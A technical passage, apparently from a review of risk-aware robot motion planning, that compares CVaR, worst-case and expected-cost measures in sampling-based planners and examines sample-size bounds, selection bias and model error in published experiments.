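CVaR with $\alpha = 0.1$ averages the worst two rollouts. This gives $(10 + 0)/2 = 5$ for plan A and 1 for plan B, so the scores become $12 - 5\lambda$ and $10 - \lambda$. Plan B now wins once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. The other measures divide as follows:

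| Risk measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan B wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.5 | 1 | never |
| Probability of violation | 0.05 | 1 | never |
| Value at risk, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0 | 1 | never |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 5 | 1 | $\lambda > 0.5$ |
| Entropic risk, $\theta = 1$ | 7.0 | 1 | $\lambda > 0.33$ |
| Worst-case cost | 10 | 1 | $\lambda > 0.22$ |

The result also depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.25$, plan A's CVaR falls to 2, and plan B scores better only if $\lambda$ exceeds 2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, both plans have a CVaR of 1, and plan B does not score better for any value of $\lambda$.

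Whether plan B is the safer choice depends on what the cost measures. If it measures damage, with 1 a scratch and 10 a wrecked robot, most operators would accept plan B's scratch. If it counts steps inside a zone where people work, plan B enters the zone every time and plan A does so once in 20 attempts, so plan A is far better when the requirement is that episodes rarely contain any violation. CVaR favours plans whose bad outcomes are mild, even if those outcomes are frequent, so it suits a safety requirement only when severity matters more than frequency.

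### Costs of 0 or 1

The advantage of CVaR in that example depends on costs of different sizes. Suppose instead that the planner records only whether a rollout contains a violation, so each rollout costs 0 or 1, and let $p$ be the probability of a violation. If $p$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes contains all the violations and some safe outcomes, and its mean is $p/\alpha$. If $p$ is at least $\alpha$, the worst fraction consists entirely of violations. Therefore

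$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\Big(1, \frac{p}{\alpha}\Big).$$

For any limit $d$ below 1, requiring $\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha \le d$ is the same as requiring a violation probability $p \le \alpha d$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $d = 0.2$, the planner accepts plans with a violation probability of at most 2%. A planner that limits the expected cost to 0.02 accepts the same plans, so using CVaR here only lowers the limit on expected cost from 0.2 to 0.02.

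As a penalty, CVaR differs little from the mean. When the violation probability $p$ is below $\alpha$, subtracting $\lambda$ times CVaR is the same as subtracting $\lambda/\alpha$ times the mean. Above $\alpha$, the CVaR penalty stops growing. With $\alpha = 0.1$, plans with violation probabilities of 15% and 90% both have a CVaR of 1, so they receive the same penalty, whereas a penalty on the mean would be larger for the second plan. If every available plan has a violation probability above $\alpha$, a planner penalising CVaR chooses between them on reward alone and may pick one that is almost certain to cause a violation.

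All the other measures in the table also depend only on $p$ in this case. Some create ties where the mean does not, but none can reverse the mean's ranking of two plans, as CVaR did with plans A and B. Such a reversal is possible only if the cost records something more, such as the number of steps in a hazard, the force of a collision or the distance to an obstacle.

Suppose a researcher replaces a limit of 0.1 on expected cost with a limit of 0.1 on CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, and the planner still records only whether a violation occurs. The highest permitted violation probability falls from 10% to 1%, so there should be fewer violations if the predictions are reasonably accurate. A limit of 0.01 on expected cost would have the same effect. To attribute an improvement to CVaR itself, the researcher would have to compare it with an expected-cost limit tuned just as carefully.

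### Adding over steps and comparing over rollouts

A planner with several rollouts can sum the predicted costs within each rollout and then take the mean or worst case across rollouts, or it can take the mean or worst case across rollouts at each step and then sum over the steps. Both orders give the same mean, but the worst case can differ greatly.

Suppose five models each predict that a moving cart will hit the robot once, but at five different steps. Each rollout has a total cost of 1, so the highest total is also 1. If the planner instead takes the highest cost at each step and adds these up, it gets 5, as if the cart hit the robot five times, although no model predicts this. The same happens with CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$, which is 1 when the planner applies it to the totals and 5 when it applies it to each step and adds the results.

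The sum of the step-by-step maxima is never lower than the cost of the worst rollout, so taking the maximum at each step is more cautious. This can be justified if no single model can be trusted over the whole horizon, because the worst outcome might combine errors from several models. But the extra caution depends on how much the models differ in when they predict costs, which may have little to do with danger. Any planner that takes a worst case over an ensemble, including the robust cross-entropy method of Liu and colleagues, has to take the maximum either before or after summing over steps, so two planners described as "worst-case" may apply quite different rules.

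Other methods keep only the most dangerous step of each rollout. Han and Zhu define a rollout's risk as its highest risk at any step, and Enwerem and colleagues use the smallest safety margin at any step. In the cart example, every rollout would have a risk of 1. This avoids counting one danger several times, but a rollout that touches a hazard for one step scores the same as one that stays inside it for eight, unless one goes deeper than the other. Enwerem and colleagues acknowledge that their margin ignores how many violations occur and how long they last.

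### Risk over the whole trajectory or at every step

Pariente and Indelman distinguish three ways of applying CVaR over time. Static CVaR applies it once, to the total cost of the trajectory. Dynamic CVaR, also called iterated or nested CVaR, works backwards from the last step. At each step it takes the CVaR of everything that can still happen and passes that number to the step before. Their own method applies CVaR to each step's cost separately and then takes the expected value over the future.

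For example, suppose a plan has eight steps, each with an independent 10% chance of a violation with a cost of 1, and let $\alpha = 0.1$. The expected total cost is 0.8. Static CVaR averages the worst 10% of trajectories, which mostly contain two or three violations, and gives about 2.4. Nested CVaR gives 8 because the worst 10% of outcomes at each step always have a cost of 1. This total requires a violation at every step, which has a probability of one in 100 million. Applying CVaR to each step separately also gives 8. A planner that nests CVaR with a seemingly moderate $\alpha$ can therefore be almost as cautious as a worst-case planner over a long horizon.

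CVaR is nested because static CVaR can make a planner change its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a robot finds a door closed, and no cost if the door is open. At a closed door, the robot can squeeze through a gap, which has a 10% chance of a cost of 5, or take a rough path with a certain cost of 1. Before the robot sets out, a planner using static CVaR with $\alpha = 0.1$ averages over exactly the cases in which the door is closed. In those cases the gap costs 0.5 on average and the rough path costs 1, so the planner selects the gap. Once the robot is at the closed door, the planner averages over the worst 10% of outcomes from there. The gap now has a CVaR of 5, so the planner switches to the rough path.

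This property is called time inconsistency, and it matters for model-predictive control because the controller recalculates its risk at every step. In *Risk-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2022), the preprint of their later conference paper, Yin and colleagues report that very strict CVaR limits made their controller perform worse overall. They attribute this to time inconsistency and suggest loosening the limit or using a time-consistent version of CVaR, but they didn't test that explanation. A simpler possibility is that a very strict limit may penalise nearly every plan, leaving the controller with few good options whatever risk measure it uses.

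Planners also differ in what they assume the robot will learn on the way. Pariente and Indelman prove that the CVaR of a cost is at least as high as its average CVaR after further observations. For example, a robot may not know now whether a hazard lies to the left or the right, but may be able to see it before it has to turn. A planner that ignores this future observation overestimates the risk of moving forward.

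### Evidence from planners with known dynamics

Several experiments have tested CVaR in planners whose designers supplied the robot's dynamics, or a probability distribution over the unknown parts. Because these planners did not have to learn the dynamics by trial and error, the results are better evidence about the use of the risk estimate than about the quality of a learned model. Most of the comparisons also changed something besides the risk measure.

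Yin and colleagues added CVaR to MPPI for a small autonomous racing car. At every time step, their controller samples 1,024 plans of 30 steps and simulates each one without disturbances to calculate its ordinary score. It then simulates each plan another 300 times with random disturbances and calculates the CVaR of those rollouts. If the CVaR exceeds a limit, the controller subtracts ten times its value from the plan's score. In the main simulation, the car drove 100 laps of a narrow track with ten obstacles. It had 80% fewer collisions than with ordinary MPPI, at about the same lap time.

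The preprint also reports results for a real 1/28-scale car, which drove ten laps with each controller. Collisions fell from 20.3 to 9.0 per lap, and the average lap time rose from 7.11 to 7.38 seconds. This is a useful reduction for a small loss of speed, but nine collisions per lap is still not safe.

These results do not isolate the effect of CVaR. Yin and colleagues gave ordinary MPPI the same total number of rollouts, about 307,000 per time step, but simulated all of them without disturbances, so it could not identify plans that would fail if something pushed the car off course. The risk-aware controller used disturbed rollouts, an additional penalty and a different risk measure. A third controller that penalised the mean cost of the same disturbed rollouts would have shown how much CVaR contributed. The cost also included a small penalty for leaving the centre of the track, so it did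 not measure safety alone.

Their controller can also exaggerate the spread of the costs before it calculates CVaR. It multiplies each rollout's distance from the mean by a factor $B$, which changes the risk number to

$$\text{mean} + B\,(\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha - \text{mean}).$$

The ten rollouts in the earlier table have a mean cost of 1 and a CVaR of 4, and setting $B = 2$ gives a risk number of 7. This is higher than the cost of any rollout, so it is no longer an average over the worst outcomes.

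#### The risk measure compared with a safety filter

Han and Zhu's controller, RCSP, comes closer to a direct comparison. It addresses cases where a robot enters a passage that looks clear but that a moving obstacle will soon block. The controller uses several hypotheses about how the obstacles will move, such as stopping, keeping their speed or giving way, and favours those that have recently predicted well. It simulates candidate movements under futures sampled from these hypotheses and scores each movement by its average progress minus a multiple of its CVaR. A separate safety filter then checks the chosen movement over a short distance and replaces it if it comes too close to an obstacle.

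They tested the controller and several reduced versions in two simulated environments, with 30 runs in each:

| Version | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, filter, updated hypotheses | 100% | 0% |
| CVaR, filter, fixed hypotheses | 100% | 0% |
| Mean risk, filter | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| CVaR, no filter | 18.3% | 46.7% |

Replacing CVaR with the mean added one collision in 60 runs, whereas removing the filter added 28. Han and Zhu conclude that both CVaR and the filter are central to the controller's success, but the evidence is much stronger for the filter. The CVaR versions also kept slightly more distance from obstacles and had a slightly lower safety cost than the mean version.

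Further experiments support the same conclusion. In another simulator, the filter supervised the commands of a standard navigation system without any CVaR planning. The collision rate was 3.3%, compared with 46.7% for the best standard controller without the filter. On a Safety Gymnasium task, a related controller with CVaR and a filter had the same results as the filter alone, with a 95% success rate and a 5% collision rate in 20 episodes. Han and Zhu explain that the robot could observe nearly everything it needed in that task, so planning over uncertain futures could improve little.

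The filter wasn't sufficient everywhere, though. In the first two environments, a controller that combined conventional planning with a local safety constraint collided in 91.7% of runs. This suggests that simulating possible futures mattered, even though how they were summarised made little difference. On DynaBARN, a public benchmark for robots moving among obstacles, the full controller succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 96.7% for DWA and 93.3% for TEB, two established local planners.

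#### Whether worst-case planners freeze

Han and Zhu also argue against using only the worst rollout, because it would determine the whole risk score even if it were extremely unlikely or a model error. The robot may then "brake, hesitate", take long detours or fail to reach its goal, even when most rollouts are safe. CVaR reduces this problem by averaging the worst rollout with others in the tail.

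Worst-case planners tend to become more cautious as they simulate more rollouts, even when the danger is unchanged, because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme outcome. If 1% of rollouts have an extreme outcome, a plan with 100 rollouts has a 63% chance of including at least one. CVaR has less of this problem if the tail contains enough rollouts, but with ten rollouts and $\alpha = 0.1$ the tail is a single rollout, so CVaR equals the worst case. The error in estimating such a small tail is a separate problem.

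Han and Zhu did not test a worst-case planner, so their experiments do not show how often one would freeze. It is also unclear whether a single rollout that predicts a hazard should count for less, since the model that produced it may be the only correct one.

Enwerem and colleagues tested something very close to a worst-case planner. In their simulation, a robotic arm has to insert a box into a partly filled slot. The arm's estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 mm, and the box has only 8.75 mm of clearance on each side. At each time step, their MPPI controller simulates each of 64 plans for 16 possible slot positions and widths. It penalises a plan if the CVaR of its safety violations is above zero, and also includes CVaR in its measure of task performance.

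They tried three confidence levels, with 11 trials each. At 0.50, the controller succeeded in 55% of trials and the box struck its surroundings in 27%. At 0.90 and 0.95, there were no such contacts, and the success rates were 73% and 82%. With 16 rollouts per plan, a confidence level of 0.95 leaves only one rollout in the tail, so the controller that succeeded most often used the worst sampled case for both safety and performance, and it did not freeze. But the difference between 73% and 82% is only one trial, and the task did not have the moving obstacles that Han and Zhu had in mind.

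The small number of trials limits the other conclusions too. Contact occurred in three of 11 trials at one setting and none of 11 at the other, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five even if the settings were equally safe. The experiment also does not compare CVaR with expected cost, because even at a confidence level of 0.50, which Enwerem and colleagues describe as roughly risk-neutral, CVaR averages the worst half of outcomes. In the ten-rollout example, that average would be 2, twice the mean. Enwerem and colleagues also raised the confidence levels for safety and performance together, so either change could account for the improvement.

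Their other baseline did not use CVaR. It planned for a single estimate of the slot's position and ignored the spread of possible positions, much as ordinary MPPI did in the racing experiment. It had no contacts by the same measure but succeeded in only 50% of trials. Enwerem and colleagues point out that this compares two complete controllers and does not isolate the effect of CVaR.

The safety margin is positive when a rollout is safe and negative when it is not, and CVaR averages the margins of the worst rollouts, whether positive or negative. A safe rollout can therefore offset a violation in another. If the two worst rollouts have margins of −1 mm and +3 mm, the average is 1 mm and the plan passes despite the violation. Setting all positive margins to zero before averaging would prevent this, but the planner would then reject any plan with a violation among its worst rollouts.

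Enwerem and colleagues prove that if the exact CVaR stays within its limit at a confidence level of 0.90, the planned trajectory is safe with a probability of at least 90%. For $T$ successive plans, the probability that all are safe is at least $1 - 0.1T$, a bound that reaches zero after ten plans, or half a second of operation. This bound is cautious because successive plans overlap. But both guarantees assume an exact CVaR, so neither covers the sampled controller, which uses only 16 rollouts and a soft penalty.

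#### Planning when the current state is uncertain

Pariente and Indelman's experiments provide the clearest evidence that the risk measure can matter. They study partially observable problems (POMDPs), in which the agent does not know its exact state and keeps a probability distribution over possible states, called a belief. The planners they test search a tree of possible actions and observations instead of using CEM or MPPI. The standard version averages each step's cost over 200 possible states, while their version averages only the worst 10%. They also tested a version with nested CVaR.

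They ran every planner for 500 episodes on each of four simulated tasks. The table gives the average number of dangerous encounters per episode for planners based on POMCPOW, one of their two search methods, with the share of episodes that reached the goal in brackets:

| Task | Expected cost | Nested CVaR | CVaR of each step's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark (navigation) | 2.28 (100%) | 0.31 (100%) | 0.45 (100%) |
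| PushPOMDP (pushing an object) | 2.79 (64%) | 2.18 (71%) | 1.66 (33%) |
| LaserTag (pursuit) | 4.03 (100%) | 0.02 (100%) | 0.04 (100%) |
| PacMan (avoiding ghosts) | 0.90 (no goal) | 0.63 (no goal) | 0.57 (no goal) |

The LaserTag result follows from the design of the task, which resembles the choice between plans A and B. Each step in a danger area has a 90% chance of a reward of 10 and a 10% chance of a loss of 90. These average to zero, so a planner using expected cost has no reason to avoid the area. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ takes the large loss into account. The task shows that expected cost can miss a serious danger, but not how often real tasks have costs balanced this way.

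In the object-pushing task, CVaR of each step's cost reduced collisions by about 40%, but the share of episodes that reached the goal fell from 64% to 33%. The route to the goal passes close to an obstacle, so a planner that gives so much weight to the worst possible states often takes a detour or abandons the push. Nested CVaR reduced collisions less but reached the goal in 71% of episodes. With PFT-DPW, the other search method, nested CVaR led to more collisions than expected cost did (3.60 compared with 2.83). Neither form of CVaR was consistently better than the other.

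Pariente and Indelman tuned each planner separately for each task, so the planners differed in more than their risk measure. On LightDark, the POMCPOW planner with expected cost searched 15 steps ahead, while the version with CVaR searched only two. They tuned all the planners to reduce the same CVaR-based cost, which was fair in one sense, but the expected-cost planners therefore used settings that weren't chosen for the objective they were minimising.

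A further test makes the tuning a less likely explanation. Pariente and Indelman varied $\alpha$ for the planners based on PFT-DPW on LightDark and LaserTag. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR equals expected cost, so any remaining difference must come from the other settings or from chance. The two planners then had nearly equal average costs, 109.9 and 107.3 on LightDark and 13.6 and 14.6 on LaserTag. The gap grew as $\alpha$ fell, and on LaserTag the expected-cost planner's CVaR-based cost rose to 167.1 at $\alpha = 0.01$, while the CVaR planner's stayed around 20. Part of this growth comes from the score itself, which is based on rarer and worse outcomes as $\alpha$ falls and is also what the CVaR planner minimises. But the number of dangerous encounters, a measure that doesn't depend on $\alpha$, also fell sharply with PFT-DPW at $\alpha = 0.1$, from 2.16 to 0.61 per episode on LightDark and from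 2.38 to 0.14 on LaserTag.

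## How wrong a risk estimate from few rollouts can be

Planners usually estimate a plan's risk from a small number of rollouts, often between 4 and 20. By chance, these may contain fewer bad outcomes than the plan's true risk would produce on average. The planner also compares hundreds of plans and tends to choose one whose rollouts went unusually well. The model that produced the rollouts may also not match the real environment. More rollouts reduce the errors from chance and selection, but not those from the model.

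### What a small sample can show

Suppose a plan's 20 rollouts contain no violations. If the rollouts are independent and the model gives the plan a violation probability of $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{20}$. This is 67% for $p$ = 2% and 12% for $p$ = 10%, and it falls to 5% at about $p$ = 14%. At 95% confidence, 20 clean rollouts therefore rule out only violation probabilities above 14%. For $n$ clean rollouts, the upper bound is

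$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Clean rollouts | Upper bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Rollouts from an ensemble are often not independent. If five models produce four rollouts each, and the four rollouts from any one model always agree about whether the path is clear, then the 20 rollouts provide only as much information as five independent ones. The bound therefore rises from 14% to 45%.

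Estimating a rare outcome takes far more rollouts than estimating an average. If the standard deviation of a plan's reward is half its mean, the average over 20 rollouts is typically within about 11% of the true mean. For a violation probability of 2%, the typical error with 20 rollouts is 3.1 percentage points, which is larger than the probability. Reducing that error to a tenth of the probability would take 4,900 rollouts.

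CVaR has the same difficulty because it uses only the worst few rollouts. With costs of 0 or 1, a violation probability of 2% and $\alpha = 0.1$, the exact CVaR is 0.2. A planner with 20 rollouts averages the worst two, so it gets 0 in 67% of cases, 0.5 in 27% and 1 in 6%. If the limit on CVaR is 0.1, the planner should reject this plan, but accepts it about two thirds of the time.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) derives upper bounds that do not depend on the shape of the cost distribution. For $k$ violations in $n$ rollouts, the bound is the highest violation probability at which $k$ or fewer violations would occur with probability at least 5%. This gives the formula above when there are no violations, and 22% when there is one violation in 20 rollouts.

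Their bounds on the mean and CVaR also require a known maximum cost, since an outcome too rare to appear in the sample could otherwise be arbitrarily bad. They calculate a fraction

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error, here 5%. The bound then treats the lowest-cost fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sample as if it had the maximum cost. With 100 rollouts, $\varepsilon$ is about 12%. This already covers more than the worst 10% of outcomes, so the bound on CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is simply the maximum cost. The bounds become informative only above a minimum number of rollouts:

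| Risk measure | Worst 10% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | 29 | 299 |
| CVaR | 150 | 14,979 |

The bound on the mean needs only two rollouts by the same criterion.

Even above these minimums, the bounds can be loose. With 1,000 clean rollouts of eight steps and a maximum cost of 8, the bound on the mean cost is 0.31 and the bound on CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 3.1. The bound on the violation probability is more useful here. It is 0.3%, and since no violation can cost more than 8, the mean is at most 0.024 and CVaR at most 0.24.

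Vincent and colleagues tested their bounds on simulated walking and swimming robots, using 100 rollouts per bound and a confidence level of 80%. Each type of bound was correct at least 80% of the time. The bounds for value at risk and violation probability were fairly tight, while those for the mean and CVaR were looser.

### Choosing among many plans

These bounds apply to a plan chosen before the rollouts, but a planner simulates hundreds of plans and then chooses one based on the results.

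Suppose the planner samples 500 plans, each with a true violation probability of 2%, and simulates each one 20 times. About 334 plans will show no violations, because $0.98^{20}$ is 0.668. If the planner picks the plan with the highest reward among these, that plan's estimated risk is 0, but its true risk is 2%. Here, the selection makes the risk estimate too low but doesn't increase the true risk, because all 500 plans are equally dangerous.

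Selection can also lead to a more dangerous choice if reward and danger rise together. Suppose 400 of the plans are safe detours and 100 are shortcuts past a hazard, all with higher rewards than the detours. The planner will choose a shortcut whenever at least one of them has 20 clean rollouts:

| True violation probability of each shortcut | Average number with no violations | Chance that the planner chooses a shortcut |
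|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67 | almost 100% |
| 10% | 12 | almost 100% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 69% |
| 30% | 0.08 | 8% |

At 10%, the rollouts expose about 88 of the 100 dangerous plans, but the planner almost always finds one of the 12 they miss. CEM search can make this worse, because each round generates more shortcuts that might pass.

Decision analysts call the underlying effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the best estimated value turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their illustration, three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With 500 options it would be about 3.0.

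For costs, the corresponding inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_i \hat{C}_i\Big] \le \min_i \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{C}_i\big],$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the estimated cost of plan $i$. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side is the true cost of the best plan, so the lowest estimate is too low on average. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this from Jensen's inequality. More samples make the error smaller, but according to *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023), the probability of underestimating the chosen option's cost does not approach zero.

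### Guarantees that survive selection

One solution is to make the bounds strict enough to hold for every plan at once. If each of $m$ bounds is correct with probability $1-\delta$, and each uses its own rollouts, Vincent and colleagues show that the lowest bound is correct with a probability of at least $(1-\delta)^m$. In the worst case, 20 separate 95% bounds therefore give only 36% confidence in the one selected. To restore the intended confidence, they reduce the permitted error for each plan to

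$$\bar\delta = 1 - (1-\delta)^{1/m}.$$

They tested this correction on a simulated robotic hand that had to flip an egg of uncertain density and friction. They compared 20 plans with 30 rollouts each, chose the plan with the lowest bound on value at risk, and repeated the procedure 500 times. The bound met the required 80% confidence only with the correction. Using the same random disturbances for every plan would require a slightly stricter correction, because the results would no longer be independent.

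The correction holds however the planner chooses among the plans, as long as each plan gets its own bound, but it makes the bounds much weaker. With 500 plans, 20 clean rollouts per plan rule out only violation probabilities above 37%, compared with 14% for a single plan. Lowering the bound to 2% would take 455 clean rollouts per plan, or 227,500 in total.

Choosing a plan first and then testing it with new rollouts that had no influence on the choice takes far fewer rollouts. To show with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 2%, the planner needs 149 new rollouts without a violation, which adds about 1.5% to the 10,000 rollouts in one round of the example. A shortcut with a 10% violation probability would pass this test less than once in a million attempts. If the plan fails, the planner can test another, but each additional attempt gives a dangerous plan another chance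 to pass. Allowing up to ten attempts at the same overall confidence requires about 260 rollouts without a violation per test.

Cannon (2017), in *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds*, analyses a two-stage procedure that optimises with one set of samples and counts violations in another. The second set should be additional, because splitting a fixed sample leaves less information for choosing the plan. *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (2026) notes that evaluation on held-out data corrects the optimism but can underestimate the true value.

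Another approach is to permit a smaller share of violations in the sample than the safety limit allows. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), a method for planning robot movements, does this because a plan can meet the limit in a finite sample even when its true violation probability is higher. For example, with a 2% limit and 500 rollouts, the planner should permit only four violations instead of ten to be 95% confident that a single plan meets the limit. *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments* (2022) describes the same kind of tightening and bounds the probability that any plan accepted on the sample has a true violation probability above the limit.

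The scenario approach instead requires a plan to be safe in every sampled future, or scenario. For convex problems, its guarantees hold for the optimised plan, but plans with more adjustable numbers need more scenarios. The Point robot's plan has 16 such numbers, so the standard bound requires about 1,150 scenarios to guarantee a violation probability of at most 2% with 95% confidence.

Avoiding obstacles is not a convex problem, however. In a convex problem, the average of two acceptable plans is also acceptable, but the average of a path that passes left of a hazard and one that passes right may go through the hazard. The standard scenario bound therefore does not cover the planners described here.

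#### A bound for every possible plan

Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, prove a guarantee that does not require convexity. Their planner limits the CVaR of the largest constraint violation along the trajectory, estimated from $M$ samples. With a probability of at least $1-\beta$, the chosen plan's true CVaR exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if

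$$M \ge \frac{\big(\tilde C + \bar h\sqrt{2\ln(1/\beta)}\big)^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The constant $\bar h$ bounds the size of the quantities in the calculation, and $\tilde C$ grows with the number of control values and with how sharply the constraint responds to them. The proof bounds the sampling error for all permitted plans at once, so the bound still holds for whichever plan a search selects. Tightening the limit by $\epsilon$ would ensure that the selected plan meets the original limit.

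The proof assumes independent samples from the true distribution and a bounded set of plans with finitely many control values. The dynamics and the constraint must also vary smoothly enough that a small change in state or control never causes a sudden jump. A cost that switches from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard violates this assumption, but one based on distance to the hazard can satisfy it. The bounds of Vincent and colleagues do not require this smoothness.

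Lew and colleagues call their bound conservative and do not calculate its constants for their experiments. In their drone task, the planner chooses 61 variables (60 control values and a threshold for CVaR). The constant $\tilde C$ includes a factor of 256 and the square root of the number of variables. If every other quantity in it were 1, the bound would require roughly 400 million samples to guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

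In one experiment, a drone carried a load of unknown mass past three obstacles of uncertain shape. The planner used 50 samples to choose each plan, which was then tested on 10,000 new samples. The limit on CVaR was 0. Over 30 runs at each setting, the median CVaR on the new samples was 0.01, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.00 for $\alpha$ = 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Selection bias would produce small excesses like these. In a driving task with a pedestrian, the median stayed below the limit at every setting.

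The estimates were therefore much better than the theory guaranteed, probably in part because Lew and colleagues measured distances instead of recording only collisions, so a near miss also provided information about danger. But 50 samples are still too few to distinguish very small tails. In the driving task, CVaR equals the worst of the 50 samples at both $\alpha$ = 1% and $\alpha$ = 2%, so both settings impose the same rule. The measured violation rates were nearly the same, at 0.2% and 0.3%.

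### Choosing which rollouts to check

A robot that replans several times a second may not have time for hundreds of rollouts per plan. *Hilbert Space Embedding-based Trajectory Optimization for Multi-Modal Uncertain Obstacle Trajectory Prediction* (2023) reports that drawing more than 100 samples of an obstacle's future path in real time could be difficult. In one set of simulations by Han and Zhu, their full controller had a latency of 0.54 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for a simple local planner.

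Sharma and Singh (2025), in *Trajectory Optimization Under Stochastic Dynamics Leveraging Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, address cases where checking a rollout for collisions is the expensive part. Their method, MPC-MMD, simulates many rollouts but checks only a few representative ones. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that a program can calculate from samples. For each plan, the method works as follows:

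1. It draws $N$ random disturbances to the acceleration and $N$ to the steering, and combines them in every possible way to produce $N^2$ rollouts.
2. It selects $N$ of these rollouts and assigns them weights, so that the weighted selection resembles the full set as closely as possible according to MMD. A cross-entropy search chooses the rollouts, and a formula gives the best weights for each selection.
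3. It checks only the selected rollouts for collisions. Each receives a value of 0 if it is safe, or the size of its worst constraint violation if it is not.
4. It uses the MMD between these weighted values and a distribution with every value equal to 0 as the plan's risk.

The risk is zero if every checked rollout is safe. If rollouts with a total weight of $w$ all violate the constraint by the same amount $r$, the squared MMD that the method minimises is

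$$2w^2\big(1-e^{-r/\sigma}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale on which the method compares violations. Halving the weight of the unsafe rollouts reduces the risk to a quarter. Making a violation larger increases the risk only up to a ceiling, whereas CVaR keeps rising.

Sharma and Singh compared this method with the same planner using CVaR. They generated 200 random road scenes with three stationary obstacles, planned a path in each, and then simulated many disturbed versions of that path to measure its true collision rate. They also tested a simpler version of their method with only $N$ rollouts and no selection. With the stronger Gaussian disturbances, the median and worst collision rates across scenes were:

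| Collision checks per plan ($N$) | MPC-MMD | MMD without selection | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9% (worst 31.4%) | 4.2% (worst 32.2%) | 5.0% (worst 39.9%) |
| 4 | 2.8% (worst 15.0%) | 1.8% (worst 10.9%) | 3.1% (worst 17.7%) |
| 6 | 1.0% (worst 9.0%) | 0.9% (worst 9.3%) | 1.7% (worst 11.5%) |

Every chosen path had an estimated risk of exactly zero under the measure used to choose it. This happens because each estimate uses few rollouts and the planner favors plans with low estimated risk, and switching from CVaR to MMD does not prevent it. Even without selection, six independent collision-free rollouts rule out only collision probabilities above 39% at 95% confidence.

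MPC-MMD also had lower collision rates than CVaR in most of the other tests, including those with a moving obstacle. But MPC-MMD simulated $N^2$ rollouts and the CVaR planner only $N$, though both made the same number of collision checks. The version of MPC-MMD without rollout selection is a fairer comparison of the risk measures. It usually had fewer collisions than CVaR, and in the table it did about as well as the full method. Selecting the rollouts helped more with weaker disturbances and six collision checks, where it reduced the median collision rate from 0.6% to 0.2% and the worst from 8.4% to 4.0%.

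The differences were larger in a driving simulator, where the car replanned continually with two checked rollouts per plan. Under the stronger Gaussian disturbances, MPC-MMD collided in 0% of runs in one town and 4% in another, compared with 15% and 17% for CVaR. Sharma and Singh report 50 runs per town, but rates of 15% and 17% are impossible with 50 runs, so it is unclear how many runs these figures represent.

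MPC-MMD took 0.18 seconds per planning step and the CVaR planner took 0.10. MPC-MMD without selection was as fast as the CVaR planner and still had fewer collisions in most of the driving tests. A CVaR planner could have used the extra 0.08 seconds to check more rollouts, but Sharma and Singh did not test this. That might be a better use of the time for a robot that can check for collisions quickly.

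### More rollouts from a wrong model

The bounds above concern the violation probability that the model predicts, $p_{\text{model}}$. The robot's safety depends on the probability in the real environment, $p_{\text{real}}$. The error in an estimate $\hat p$ therefore has two parts:

$$\hat p - p_{\text{real}} = \underbrace{(\hat p - p_{\text{model}})}_{\text{sampling and selection}} + \underbrace{(p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{real}})}_{\text{model error}}.$$

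As the number of new rollouts of the chosen plan grows, $\hat p$ approaches $p_{\text{model}}$, but the model error stays the same. In the earlier wet-floor example, even a million rollouts would all show the robot braking in time.

Additional rollouts can even turn a correct upper bound into an incorrect one. Vincent and colleagues assume that the simulator matches reality exactly, and point out that more precise bounds are more sensitive to violations of this assumption. Suppose a model gives a plan a violation probability of 2%, but the real probability is 5%. A 95% upper bound then behaves as follows:

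| Rollouts | Typical upper bound | How often the bound is at least the real 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | always |
| 100 | 6.2% | 60% of the time |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | almost never |

With 1,000 rollouts, the planner gets a precise estimate of the model's probability, but that probability differs from the real one. The bound from 20 rollouts covers the difference only because it is so loose. A designer who knows that the real probability is at most three percentage points higher than the model's can add three points to the bound, but can't learn the size of that gap from the model's rollouts.

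Selection also favours plans whose cost the model underestimates. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) studies this in planners that use learned models. If prediction errors are large, the plan with the lowest predicted cost among many is usually the one whose cost the model underestimates most. A larger search then lowers the predicted cost much more than the real one. Suppose the true costs and the prediction errors are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. On average, 90% of the chosen plan's apparent advantage is then prediction error. Testing the plan again with new rollouts from the same model would not reveal this, because they would contain the same error.

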